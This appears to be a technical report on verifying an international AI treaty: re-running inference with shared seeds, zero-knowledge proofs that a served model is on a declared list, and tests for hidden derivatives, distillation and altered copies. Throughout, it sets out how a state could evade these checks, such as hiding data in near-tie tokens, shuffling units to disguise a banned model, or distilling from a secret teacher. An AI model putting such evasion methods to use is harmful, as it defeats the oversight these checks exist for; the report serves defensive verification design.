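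In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues published their own test, which accumulates evidence from one answer to the next. It checks for mismatches where the scores of the two leading tokens were far apart, because rounding rarely causes these. The evidence starts at 1. Suppose honest servers produce such a mismatch in at most 10% of answers. The test might then multiply the evidence by 5.5 after an answer with a mismatch and by 0.5 after one without. For an honest server, the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. The test raises an alarm if the evidence reaches 200, which has at most a 0.5% chance of happening to an honest server, however long the monitoring lasts. The researchers allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring the honest mismatch rate.

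They tried the test on simulated sequences of 250 answers, resampled from real ones. It raised no false alarms. Its success against attacks depended heavily on whether the attacker knew the seed:

| Model | Honest answers with a mismatch | Attacks caught, seed unknown | Attacks caught, seed known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87.2% | 100% | 1.7% |
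| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.8% | 100% | 0% |

The last column covers the fastest rate of hidden transmission tested with a known seed. At slower rates, the test also missed many attacks on the first two models. An attacker who knows the seed can restrict changes to near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. The last two models, both mixture-of-experts models, had more honest mismatches among which an attacker could hide changes, although four models are too few to show that the design was the cause.

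A state that runs its own servers would normally know the seeds, so the last column is the relevant one for a treaty. The guarantee against false alarms also requires a calibration period in which the server is known to be running as declared. A hostile state could run unusually noisy software during that period to make later cheating look normal. Inspectors would do better to calibrate on a trusted cluster with the same type of chip.

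### Which claims the evidence supports

Some re-execution methods compare the model's internal values instead of its words. Karvonen and colleagues developed one that detects rounding to 4 bits from only two tokens. A match is excellent evidence that an answer is consistent with M, but it does not show that M generated it. A company could generate the answer with a secret model, then run M over the finished text and record internal values that would match the re-execution perfectly.

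A shared seed makes this much harder because it almost completely determines M's output. A secret model could pass only by giving nearly the same answer as M. But the state must not be able to choose the seed. If M gave each of the first three words of a secret model's answer a 10% chance, the state could expect to find a seed that made M produce all three after trying about 1,000 seeds. Rinberg and colleagues therefore want a trusted source to generate the seeds, tie them to particular requests and limit retries.

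The state must not be able to invent the question either. Otherwise, it could ask M to repeat a text that a secret model had written, and an honest re-run would produce the same text. The gateway therefore hashes incoming traffic as well, so a question made up inside the data centre would have no matching record.

| Method | The answer is consistent with M | M produced the answer | Nothing else ran |
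|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hash at loading | Does not test individual answers | Yes, if trusted software also shows that the code used those weights | Only if certificates cover all the chips' time |
| Re-run comparing internal values | Yes | No | No |
| Re-run with a shared seed | Yes | Largely, if the state controls neither the seed nor the question | No |
| Gateway with random, seeded re-runs | Yes, for most of the recorded traffic | As above, for most of the recorded traffic | No, but it limits what hidden work can send out |

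The limit in the last row still allows a lot of hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Rinberg and colleagues' results that a state could hide about 0.1 bits in each token without failing the re-run. A cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could then send 40 megabits a second, enough to carry roughly a million tokens of plain text from a secret model each second. The fastest hidden transmission that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' test missed completely, at 0.03 bits per token, would still carry 12 megabits a second from the same cluster.

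As with training, the best remedy is to eliminate the rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues point out that many systems already repeat calculations exactly if the hardware, software and batch of questions are the same. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that makes the results of one of its large mixture-of-experts models repeatable whatever the batch, reportedly with little loss of speed. Inspectors would still need the same type of chip as the state, or a program that imitates its rounding. Cryptographic proofs could replace the re-run, but they are far too slow for a busy service.

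Even exact matches would cover only the work the state recorded. Cankaya and colleagues argue that once inspectors have confirmed enough of the declared work, the chips would have had no time left for anything else. That holds only if the declared work fills the chips' capacity. A chatbot that is busy by day and quiet at night could leave half its chips free to train a secret model, and the traffic records would look the same as if those chips had been idle. Inspectors would need another measure of chip use, such as power consumption, to tell the difference.

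## Proving in zero knowledge that a running model is on the list

To re-run a sample of answers, a state has to load its weights into a facility that both sides trust. China might refuse to load its best model, and the two governments might never agree on who should build the facility. A zero-knowledge proof would let China keep the weights on its own machines and give inspectors only a file to check.

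### What the state would prove

Suppose China has published the root of its Merkle tree for a list of 40 models. Inspectors have a question x, an answer y and the seed r that fixed the random choices in the answer. China would prove that it knows some weights W, an entry and six hashes for which two things are true:

1. **Membership.** The entry and the six hashes lead to the published root, and the entry contains a commitment to W.
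2. **Inference.** Running W on x with seed r gives exactly y.

China keeps W, the entry and the six hashes secret. Inspectors learn that one of the 40 listed models gives this answer to this question, but not which one. If the conversation is confidential too, China could hide x and y and prove that they match a hash that the gateway at the data centre recorded.

Both parts must concern the same W. Otherwise China could prove membership for a harmless model and inference for a secret one.

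### Turning a model into arithmetic

Proof systems work with whole numbers, but a model's weights are mostly fractions. The usual solution is fixed-point arithmetic, which multiplies the fractions by a scale and rounds them. With a scale of 16, a weight of 0.7 becomes 11 and an input of 0.9 becomes 14. Their product is 154, which has a scale of 16 × 16. Dividing by 16 and rounding gives 10, which stands for 10/16 = 0.625, compared with the exact answer of 0.63.

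*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system whose whole numbers also wrap around, returning to 0 after 2<sup>31</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup>, about 2.1 billion. A cheat could exploit this, because a total that wrapped around might make a false result look correct. Sable therefore limits the size of the numbers at every step. For example, multiplying 32,768 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adding the products gives at most about 537 million, which is too small to wrap around.

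Sums like this make up most of a model's work, because they are the building blocks of matrix multiplication. Inspectors can check them without repeating them by using the sumcheck protocol, which Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe as a core part of modern systems. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 5 and the weights are 2 and 4, so the result is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The check goes like this:

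1. The state treats each pair of numbers as a straight line. The inputs become a(z) = 3 + 2z, which equals 3 at z = 0 and 5 at z = 1. The weights become b(z) = 2 + 2z.
2. It multiplies the lines and sends the inspector the result, g(z) = 6 + 10z + 4z<sup>2</sup>.
3. The inspector checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
4. The inspector picks a random number, say 10, and calculates g(10) = 506.
5. The state shows that a(10) = 23 and b(10) = 22, and the inspector confirms that 23 × 22 = 506.

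If the state had claimed a result of 27, it would have needed a different formula in step 2, such as 7 + 10z + 3z<sup>2</sup>. That formula passes step 3 but gives 407 at z = 10. A false formula can agree with the true one at no more than two points, so a random choice among 2.1 billion would miss the error less than once in a billion times. Sable chooses from a much larger set, and Solberg puts the chance of missing a false claim at 2<sup>−103</sup> per round.

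A longer sum needs more rounds, but each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million products takes only 20. The inspector does not have to be present to pick the random numbers, because the state can derive them by hashing everything it has sent so far. Because the hash covers each formula, the state must fix the formula before it learns where to evaluate it.

In step 5, the value 22 depends on the weights, and the state proves that value with the commitment to W. The value 23 depends on the output of the model's previous layer. The state proves that output in the same way, working backwards through the layers to the question.

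For steps in a model that are not simple sums or products, such as calculating an exponential, the two sides agree on a public table of inputs and outputs, and the state proves that every pair it used is in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 16-bit inputs, which allow 65,536 entries.

Tables also prevent cheating in the rounding. To round 154/16, the state adds 8 to 154 and divides by 16, which gives 10 with a remainder of 2. It then proves that the remainder is in a table of the numbers from 0 to 15. Without the table, it could claim that the answer was 9 with a remainder of 18.

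These proofs take a lot of computation because they cover so many steps. Even GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million weights, needs more than a billion constraints as a single proof, by Wang's count. For a model with 32 billion weights and a text of 16,384 tokens, Solberg's system has to commit to about 600 billion numbers and prove about 700 billion table lookups.

### One commitment for both parts

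The commitment to W must let the state prove values such as b(10) = 22 without revealing the weights. An ordinary hash can't do this, so the state would use a polynomial commitment, which fixes a formula built from all the weights and lets the state prove the formula's value at any point. The membership part of the proof shows that this commitment is in an entry on the list, and the inference part uses the weights fixed by the same commitment.

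Other checks, such as the snapshots that chips log, still need an ordinary hash. The state could put both values in the entry and prove once that they come from the same weights. Solberg has built a way to prove calculations of BLAKE3, a fast hash function, in 2.8 microseconds per block of up to 64 bytes. A 200-gigabyte file would take at least 2.4 hours on one graphics card, so this is practical once per model but not for every answer.

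Proving membership takes hardly any time compared with proving the inference. The six hashes and a short entry might come to 20 blocks, which would take less than a tenth of a millisecond to prove.

Keeping the entry secret is harder. If inspectors see the same polynomial commitment with a thousand answers, they know that one model produced all of them, even if they can't find its place in the tree. To prevent this, the state could make a second proof that it holds a valid inference proof for some commitment on the list. The second proof has to cover checking the first. For a 4,096-token text in Sable, that includes 4.2 million hash blocks, which take about 12 seconds at the speed above. Solberg has built only some of the parts.

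The best-known alternative is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says might help check limits on the pace of AI development. In both systems, the proof concerns one known commitment, and neither system yet proves that an answer came from an unidentified entry on a list.

A model's architecture could also reveal which entry on the list it is. Most proof systems assume that the architecture is public, so inspectors could tell a proof for a model with 32 billion weights from a proof for one with 400 billion. If 12 of China's 40 models shared an architecture, a proof could hide which of the 12 gave an answer, but inspectors would know that it was not one of the other 28. A state could make every proof look like one for the largest model on its list, but each proof would then take as much computation as one for that model.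 Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, wants to hide the architecture too, but leaves hiding the differences between architectures for later work.

A system that lacks the zero-knowledge property can leak the weights. In the worked example, the inspector learned that b(10) = 22, and one more value of b would have been enough to calculate both weights. Zero-knowledge systems mix in random numbers so that the values they reveal can't be used to calculate the weights. Sable doesn't do this, and Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. At 3,200 proofs a day, that would take less than a week. FlashProve hides the weights, but the state has to make a new commitment after about every 16 million requests. Song's design has no such limit.

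### Differences between the proved model and the one users get

Chips normally run models in floating point, a format that adjusts the scale of each number separately. The results then depend on the order of the calculation, as they do in re-execution. A proof needs one exact answer, so both Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a whole-number version.

The replacement's output sometimes differs from the original's. Solberg compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that they ranked the same next token first at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve's model, Solberg cites disagreement at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. One different token can change the rest of an answer. If disagreements were independent, the two Qwen versions would give the same 20-token answer only about 5% of the time. An honest state that served the floating-point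 version would therefore often be unable to prove its answers.

The state could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to users and putting that version on the list. The model would lose some quality, though perhaps not much. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

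Serving a whole-number model would also eliminate the rounding differences that complicate re-execution. A proof would then add little to a re-run if the two sides already have a trusted cluster. The proof is more useful if they can't agree on a cluster or want other governments to be able to check the result themselves.

Song instead leaves the floating-point model in place. Software records the computation while the model serves users, and the state later proves that each step in a random sample is correct to within a rounding tolerance. In tests on five models, the method did not wrongly reject any of 1.85 million blocks, most of them matrix multiplications.

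Song designed this method to catch companies that save money by substituting cheaper models, and its default settings are too lenient for a treaty. A provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in every answer, and still pass. Reducing these allowances to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation. Even then, a state could replace nearly one token in ten, which is more than enough to send out a secret model's output.

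Song points out that if an honest provider sometimes fails to produce a proof because of rounding, each failure reveals something about the hidden computation.

### How costs have fallen

In 2024, the zkLLM system produced a proof of about 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The system in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) produced a proof for the much smaller GPT-2 in about 25 seconds. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) cites both as evidence that complete proofs of a language model's computation have become feasible.

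Proving was still very slow compared with running the models. Sanjaya and colleagues measured zkGPT on a machine with 192 processor cores. Proving 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times longer than the 94.55 milliseconds the same machine needed to process them. They made proving up to 6.84 times faster by dividing the model and the text into parts and proving the parts at the same time.

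On a model with 7 billion weights, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof and more than two seconds to check it. Researchers have also tried to save time by proving less. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to the whole computation in about six milliseconds, then opens a few random paths through it. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. But every proof contains some of the model's weights, so the method can't be used on a secret model.

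The two leading systems for complete proofs date from November 2026:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B: about 32 billion weights, all used for every token |
| Hardware | One H100 and 24 processor cores | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Speed | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 a second |
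| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times across the models tested |
| Size of proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one core | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overhead ratios are not directly comparable because Solberg measured Sable against software running the same whole-number model, while FlashProve's developers compared it with a standard system running a floating-point version on eight H100s.

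Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens, but it does so by proving 24 requests together, and the whole batch takes nearly four minutes.

The two systems also differ in how much of an answer they prove. By default, FlashProve checks only the one token that follows a text of up to 1,024 tokens. It can check every token in an answer, but under a looser rule than requiring each to be the model's top-ranked choice. It does not check the random choices that most chatbots make. Sable checks every token, the random choices and the decision to stop. A treaty would need this fuller check, because a state could otherwise choose tokens that encode a secret message.

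The state also has to commit to each model before it can prove anything. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that this takes FlashProve about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick, so a list of 40 such models would take 26 hours on the same machine. Committing can take much longer with other systems, such as *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, which needed 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights in tests on models of up to 13 billion weights. At that rate, a model with 400 billion weights would take about 14 to 16 hours.

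The new proofs are much larger than zkLLM's, partly because they rely on hash functions. The short proofs of zkLLM depend on elliptic curves, and the cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 have cast doubt on some elliptic curves. For a treaty that might last decades, the larger proofs look like the safer choice.

### Proving every answer or a random sample

The 100,000 chips in the earlier storage example produced up to 17 trillion tokens a day. At FlashProve's speed, proving all those tokens would take about 1.8 million H100s, or 18 for every chip that serves users. The measured ratio of 72 is higher because, as Song notes, it compares proving with the time a chip takes to process existing text, which is faster than generating new text.

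Inspectors would also struggle, because they would receive about 17 billion proofs a day, each covering 1,024 tokens. A day's proofs would fill 317 petabytes and keep about four million processor cores busy. The state would reach a FlashProve commitment's limit of 16 million requests in less than a minute and a half.

Proving a random sample of requests is far more practical. At 3,200 challenges a day, as in the re-execution example, one H100 could prove all the sampled requests, at 1,024 tokens each, in about eight hours, assuming that a full check of every token ran at the same speed. One processor core could check the proofs in 19 hours. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU rental prices, so 3,200 a day would cost about $205. Re-execution would be cheaper, but a state could reasonably pay this much to keep its weights at home.

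Gong and colleagues describe how a provider can answer normally and prove an answer later if an auditor selects it, so the state does not have to make the proofs while users wait. As with re-execution, inspectors should select answers only after the gateway has hashed the traffic.

Long tasks would still be a problem. When a model processes a text, the work of relating its tokens to each other grows with the square of the text's length. Sable took 398 seconds to prove the processing of a 16,384-token text, and relating the tokens accounted for about half of the work. If the pattern continued, a text 16 times as long would take about 15 hours. AI agents can produce records of that length, and inspectors could not exempt them, because a state would then do its forbidden work in long tasks.

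### What an accepted proof leaves open

An accepted proof shows that an answer came from weights the state has committed to, but not that the rest of the model's inventory entry is true. Suppose China lists model M as a medical assistant, trained from an approved parent model with 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The proof would be just as valid if China had used ten times as much computation, started from a different model or trained M to help design weapons.

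The declared size is no more reliable. Gong and colleagues showed in July 2026 that a provider can obtain valid proofs for a large model while doing only the computation of a much smaller one. Inspectors would need evidence from training, such as a transcript, to check a model's origin, and they would have to test the model to check its behaviour, though *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows that a developer can prove test results without revealing the weights.

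A proof also doesn't show where or when the model ran. As Song describes it, the prover claims to have a valid record of the computation, whichever chips performed it. China could produce the proof in Beijing for an answer that supposedly came from Guizhou. Inspectors would need the gateway's hashes to connect the answer to the data centre, and other evidence to find out what else the chips there were doing. If China proved every answer, inspectors would also have to account for the work of 1.8 million proving chips.

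Both sides also depend on the software. FlashProve's developers proved the security of its protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and also wrote one of its two checking programs in Lean. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Inspectors can reduce their risk by writing another checker, since checking a proof does not require the weights. The program that makes the proofs is the greater risk for the state, because an error in it could leak the weights and it has not been formally verified.

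## Fine-tuned, distilled and altered copies of declared models

Comparing hashes and checking zero-knowledge proofs both require the running weights to match the declared weights exactly. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, train the model further or combine it with other models, and each change produces a file with an unrelated hash. Even one flipped bit changes the hash. In one common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into about 0.504, a difference no user would notice. A mismatch therefore shows only that two files differ, not by how much.

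### What survives each kind of change

A model made from another model is a derivative. How much it has in common with its parent depends on the change:

| Change | What the developer does | What stays similar |
|---|---|---|
| New file format | Saves the same numbers in a different order or layout | Every weight and every answer |
| Lower precision | Rounds the weights, for example from 16 bits to 4 | Each weight, to within the rounding, and most answers |
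| Adapter | Trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original weights fixed | All the original weights, if the adapter has its own file |
| Full fine-tuning | Continues training all the weights, usually on much less data | Most weights approximately, and the order of the model's internal units |
| Merging | Averages the weights of two or more models | A mixture of the parents' weights |
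| Distillation | Trains one model on another's answers | Some behaviour, but not necessarily any weights |

An adapter can change a model by adding relatively few weights. Most of a model's weights are in large tables called matrices. Suppose one matrix has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights. A rank-16 adapter adds two thin matrices, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192. Together they contain 262,144 numbers, 0.39% as many as in the original matrix. Multiplying them gives a full-sized table of corrections, which the software in effect adds to the original matrix.

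If the developer keeps the adapter in a separate file, the original file still has its declared hash. An inspector who hashed only that file would find a match, even though users were getting answers from a different model. The developer can instead add the adapter's corrections to the weights permanently, which may change nearly all of the 67 million weights. Anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and find that, apart from rounding, the whole difference can be computed from 262,144 numbers.

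### False alarms and disguised models

Suppose a company updates its chatbot every week to correct mistakes. Inspectors who relied on hashes alone would find 52 undeclared models a year, all harmless. They might stop investigating such mismatches and then miss a dangerous model.

If a treaty banned model X by its hash, a state could also change one weight, which would change the hash, and declare the result as a new model, Y. A ban on all derivatives of X would close this loophole only if inspectors could recognise a derivative. Conversely, the state might declare the product of a large forbidden training run as a minor update to an approved model, hoping that nobody would ask for a full record of the training.

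### Declaring a family tree

The simplest remedy is a standard file format, which a committed list needs anyway, with the weights in a fixed order and number format. For models split into shards, as in Shavit's scheme, the standard would also have to fix where each shard begins and ends. Otherwise the same model could produce different hashes when split across 64 chips and across 128.

If the state has committed separately to each one-megabyte piece of the file, changing one bit affects only one piece, and inspectors can see that the others still match. This check works for small edits, but full fine-tuning usually changes almost every piece.

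For larger changes, the inventory could list each derivative with its parent's hash and a record of what the developer did. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) suggests using hashes to check steps that always give the same result, such as rounding weights or saving them in a new format, and using other evidence to check training. Under a treaty, a trusted cluster could load the parent, repeat the declared rounding and compare the hash of the result with the one on the list. It could do the same for a merger or a permanently added adapter if the record specified the software and settings. For fine-tuning, inspectors would need a training transcript.

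*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform for keeping such records. It runs a developer's training job and produces a signed record with hashes of the data and the finished model, but it handles only fairly simple tasks, such as classifying images.

A family tree would be useful even if nobody cheated. If inspectors discovered that model M could help someone build a weapon, they could look up every declared descendant that might have the same ability. But states may not know the ancestry of older models themselves. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models, have no documented parent. The site does not verify the parents that developers list.

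### How far a copy may move from its parent

A treaty might also let a state change a declared model slightly without making a new entry. The obvious way to measure the change is the distance between the old and new weights. For example, a tiny model with weights of 3 and 4 has a size of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Changing the weights to 3.03 and 4.04 moves them by √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, or 1% of that size. A trusted cluster could calculate this for a real model in a single pass through the two weight files.

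Such a rule would suit routine updates by an honest developer, but a state could get around it by changing a model 1% at a time. Inspectors would therefore have to measure the distance from the last version they tested, rather than from the most recent one. A small distance also does not guarantee that the model behaves like its parent.

Two models can be a large distance apart and still give the same answers, because the order of a language model's many internal units is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, changes none of the model's answers. In the tiny example, swapping the weights to 4 and 3 moves the model by 28%. A state could shuffle thousands of units this way to make a banned model look unrelated to its original version.

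### Testing weights for shared ancestry

The order of the units can also reveal where a model came from. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in ordinary training moves unit 1 to the position of unit 500. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this to test whether two models grew from the same starting weights:

1. Take a layer from each model and pair every unit in one with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match.
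2. Check whether the pairs are in the same positions. In related models, unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 tends to match unit 2, and so on. In unrelated models, the matches are in random order.
3. Calculate the probability that unrelated models would match in order this well by chance.
4. Combine the results from all the layers.

If a layer had only ten units, two unrelated models would match in perfect order about once in 3.6 million comparisons. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a partial match can be overwhelming evidence that the models are related.

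Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture and about 7 billion weights each, which gave 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with probabilities too small for the computer to represent. It also correctly found no match between two models that they had trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Such low probabilities would help treaty inspectors, who would make many comparisons. If inspectors compared one new model with 40 unrelated ones and accepted a 5% risk of a false match each time, they could expect two false matches. At a threshold of one in a billion, they would expect almost none.

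Shuffling the units defeats this version of the test, so Zhu and colleagues developed another, which uses two matrices found in each layer of most modern language models. Anyone who shuffles the units apparently has to shuffle both matrices in the same way, or the model's answers change. The test matches the two models' units once with each matrix and checks whether the two sets of matches agree. It separated all the related pairs of models from the 141 unrelated pairs. It still worked when the researchers replaced a layer's matrices with new ones trained from scratch to imitate the originals. But this test has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, and nobody can list every way to disguise a model without changing its answers.

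These tests can show that two models are related, but not how closely. Llemma, one of the models in the experiment, was made by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token, that took about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, three times the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires inspectors to approve a run in advance. A state could therefore put a declared model through a large training run, and the tests would still identify the result as its descendant.

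Zhu and colleagues' tests also cannot distinguish a model's parent from its sibling. Suppose a state makes two models from the same base, one approved and one banned, and then fine-tunes the banned one. If it declares the approved model as the parent, the tests will confirm that the fine-tuned model is related to it. Inspectors would need the training transcript to determine which model was the parent. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing methods of comparing models fail in many cases where the exact relationship matters.

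Merged models are easier to trace. Nearly all merging methods add the parents' weights in fixed proportions. If a weight is 0.10 in one parent and 0.20 in the other, a merger of 60% of the first and 40% of the second gives 0.14. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate the proportions by sampling weights from the same positions in every model, which requires reading only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file. In their test of 15 public models against 8 possible parents, the method found the right parent in all 13 cases that had one and raised no false alarms in the 107 other comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 3%.

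All of these methods need the weights of both models. Inspectors could run them on a trusted cluster, but they would first have to get the suspected model into it.

### Testing ancestry through answers

If a state refuses to load a model into a trusted cluster, inspectors may still be able to query the model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same short prompts to a suspected derivative, its possible parents and a group of control models, then compares the first token of each answer. If the suspected derivative agrees with one possible parent significantly more often than with any other model, the test identifies that model as the parent.

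With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the true relationships in two collections totaling more than 600 models. Between 5% and 10% of the relationships it reported were false. On the larger collection, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of true relationships found from 56% to 77%, but false reports rose from 5% to 8% because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. The results also depended on the choice of controls. With only four controls chosen at random, more than 90% of the reports on the larger collection were false.

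Models can resemble each other because they learned from similar text. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, two models unrelated to Llama 2 made next-word predictions closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama did, even though Code Llama is derived from Llama 2. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a quick method that compares the single tokens models produce. It placed 59.5% of 163 models in the right family, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. Inspectors could use results like these to decide which models to examine first, but a government would be unwise to accuse a rival on this basis.

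*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) found stronger evidence in the order of the training data. Models remember examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones, and fine-tuning does not completely erase this pattern. The original developer tests the suspected copy on passages from the original model's training data and measures how well the copy predicts each one. If the developer shuffled the data before training, how well an unrelated model predicts a passage should not depend on when the passage appeared in training.

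The connection is weak, with correlations of only 0.001 to 0.1, but it becomes clear over many passages. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, all but six gave results that would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million times. The three models with the weakest results had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the changes that hid their origin had damaged them.

The same test suggested that one widely used research model had been trained on a different version of its dataset than the one documented. Inspectors could use the test to check an inventory's description of a model's training data.

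This method suits a case where American officials suspect that a Chinese chatbot is an altered copy of an American model. The American developer could run the test without seeing the chatbot's weights or giving its own data to China. Ideally the chatbot would supply the probability of each token, but Kuditipudi and colleagues also got good results by estimating them from ordinary answers.

A determined state might still evade tests that rely on a model's answers. Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the model to defeat the test. *Stemma* (2026), which describes a similar method, also assumes that the operator does not detect the test questions or change the answers to them. A treaty inspector could not rely on either assumption. Sending the test questions through the same gateway as ordinary traffic would make it harder for the operator to treat them differently, and re-running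 some of the answers would help to expose it.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as a legitimate and widely used technique that leading companies routinely apply to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The student can start from its own random weights and have a different architecture from the teacher. Zhu and colleagues therefore count the two as independent if they started from different weights.

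A student model may also get its weights from one model and its behaviour from another. *TokenPrint* (2026) gives the example of the smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model. Their weights came from Qwen and Llama models made by other companies. A declared family tree would need separate fields for the source of a model's weights and for any models whose answers it learned from.

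Distillation could let a state evade limits on training. The state could train a powerful teacher model in secret, use it to write training data for a student model, and declare only the student, whose own training might be well below the limit. The registry proposed by Harack and colleagues would also count the computation used for earlier models, but an inspector could apply that rule only after learning that the teacher existed.

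Researchers have had some success in identifying a student model's teacher from the student's behaviour. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first tested which candidate teacher's answers the student predicted best. This often picked the wrong teacher, because some models write text that is easy for any model to predict.

To identify a distilled model's teacher, Rawat and colleagues compared the model, called the student, with an earlier version of itself. Suppose the earlier version predicts teacher A's answers with an error of 1.20 and the student with an error of 0.90. For teacher B, the error falls only from 1.10 to 1.05. The much larger improvement for A suggests that A is the teacher. They distilled 24 small models and kept the 19 that had improved. Their method picked the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19.

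An inventory with committed checkpoints would give inspectors the earlier version of the student that the method needs, provided the checkpoint predates the distillation. The method still has other serious limits for a treaty. The experiments covered only students distilled from a single teacher in the last stage of training, and inspectors also need the teacher's answers to run the test. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a method that works without the teacher's weights, but it also requires a suspected teacher. If the teacher is a secret model, inspectors can't list it as a candidate.

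Records of requests to a model can provide better evidence of distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A joint advisory on distillation by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) contains similar allegations against six Chinese companies, including these three. Anthropic and the advisory both describe how the companies sent their requests. When a state distils its own secret model, no outside company has such records.

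The volume of data would not reveal it either. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, which the 100,000 chips in the earlier storage example could produce in less than 90 seconds.

Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting an undeclared teacher by checking the student's training data. A treaty could require the state to label any text that a model wrote, name the model, and keep the prompt and random seed used to generate it. A trusted cluster could then re-run a sample to check whether the named model produced the same text. If it did not, the text might have come from an undeclared teacher. The state could evade this check by labelling the text as human writing, which inspectors have no reliable way to disprove.

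### When a changed model needs a new entry

A developer may save thousands of checkpoints while training one model. Suppose a state has 40 models, each with 1,000 checkpoints of 200 gigabytes. A Merkle tree could easily cover all 40,000 checkpoints, but the files would total 8 petabytes. At one gigabyte a second, a single server would take about three months to hash them, and 100 servers would take less than a day.

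Storing small experiments as adapters would save a lot of space. If the 0.39% ratio held for the whole model, an adapter for a 200-gigabyte model would take up about 0.8 gigabytes. A thousand adapters would take up about 0.8 terabytes, compared with 200 terabytes for full copies.

The harder problem is deciding which models deserve attention. Inspectors could not run a full set of safety tests on 40,000 checkpoints, most of which nobody will ever use. A workable rule would require the state to record every checkpoint it keeps but make a separate entry only after certain events:

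| Event | What the state would have to do |
|---|---|
| It saves a checkpoint during a declared training run | Add the hash to a list attached to that run |
| It changes a model's format or precision, or merges it with another | Record the parents and the exact procedure before using the result |
| It starts using a model outside the team that is developing it | Make a full entry first |
| Further training since the last full entry passes an agreed total | Make a full entry, supply the transcript and repeat the safety tests |
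| It trains a model on restricted data | Make a full entry, however small the change |

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body would approve a set of small changes to a training run in advance, and the party would report any that it made. A treaty could treat routine updates, such as a chatbot's weekly corrections, in the same way. The party would send a short notice with each new hash, and the change would not set off an investigation.

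The draft's monitoring threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which also applies to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, could serve as the agreed total. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach it. The total would have to cover all training since the last full entry. Otherwise, a state could stay under it by splitting a large run into several smaller ones.

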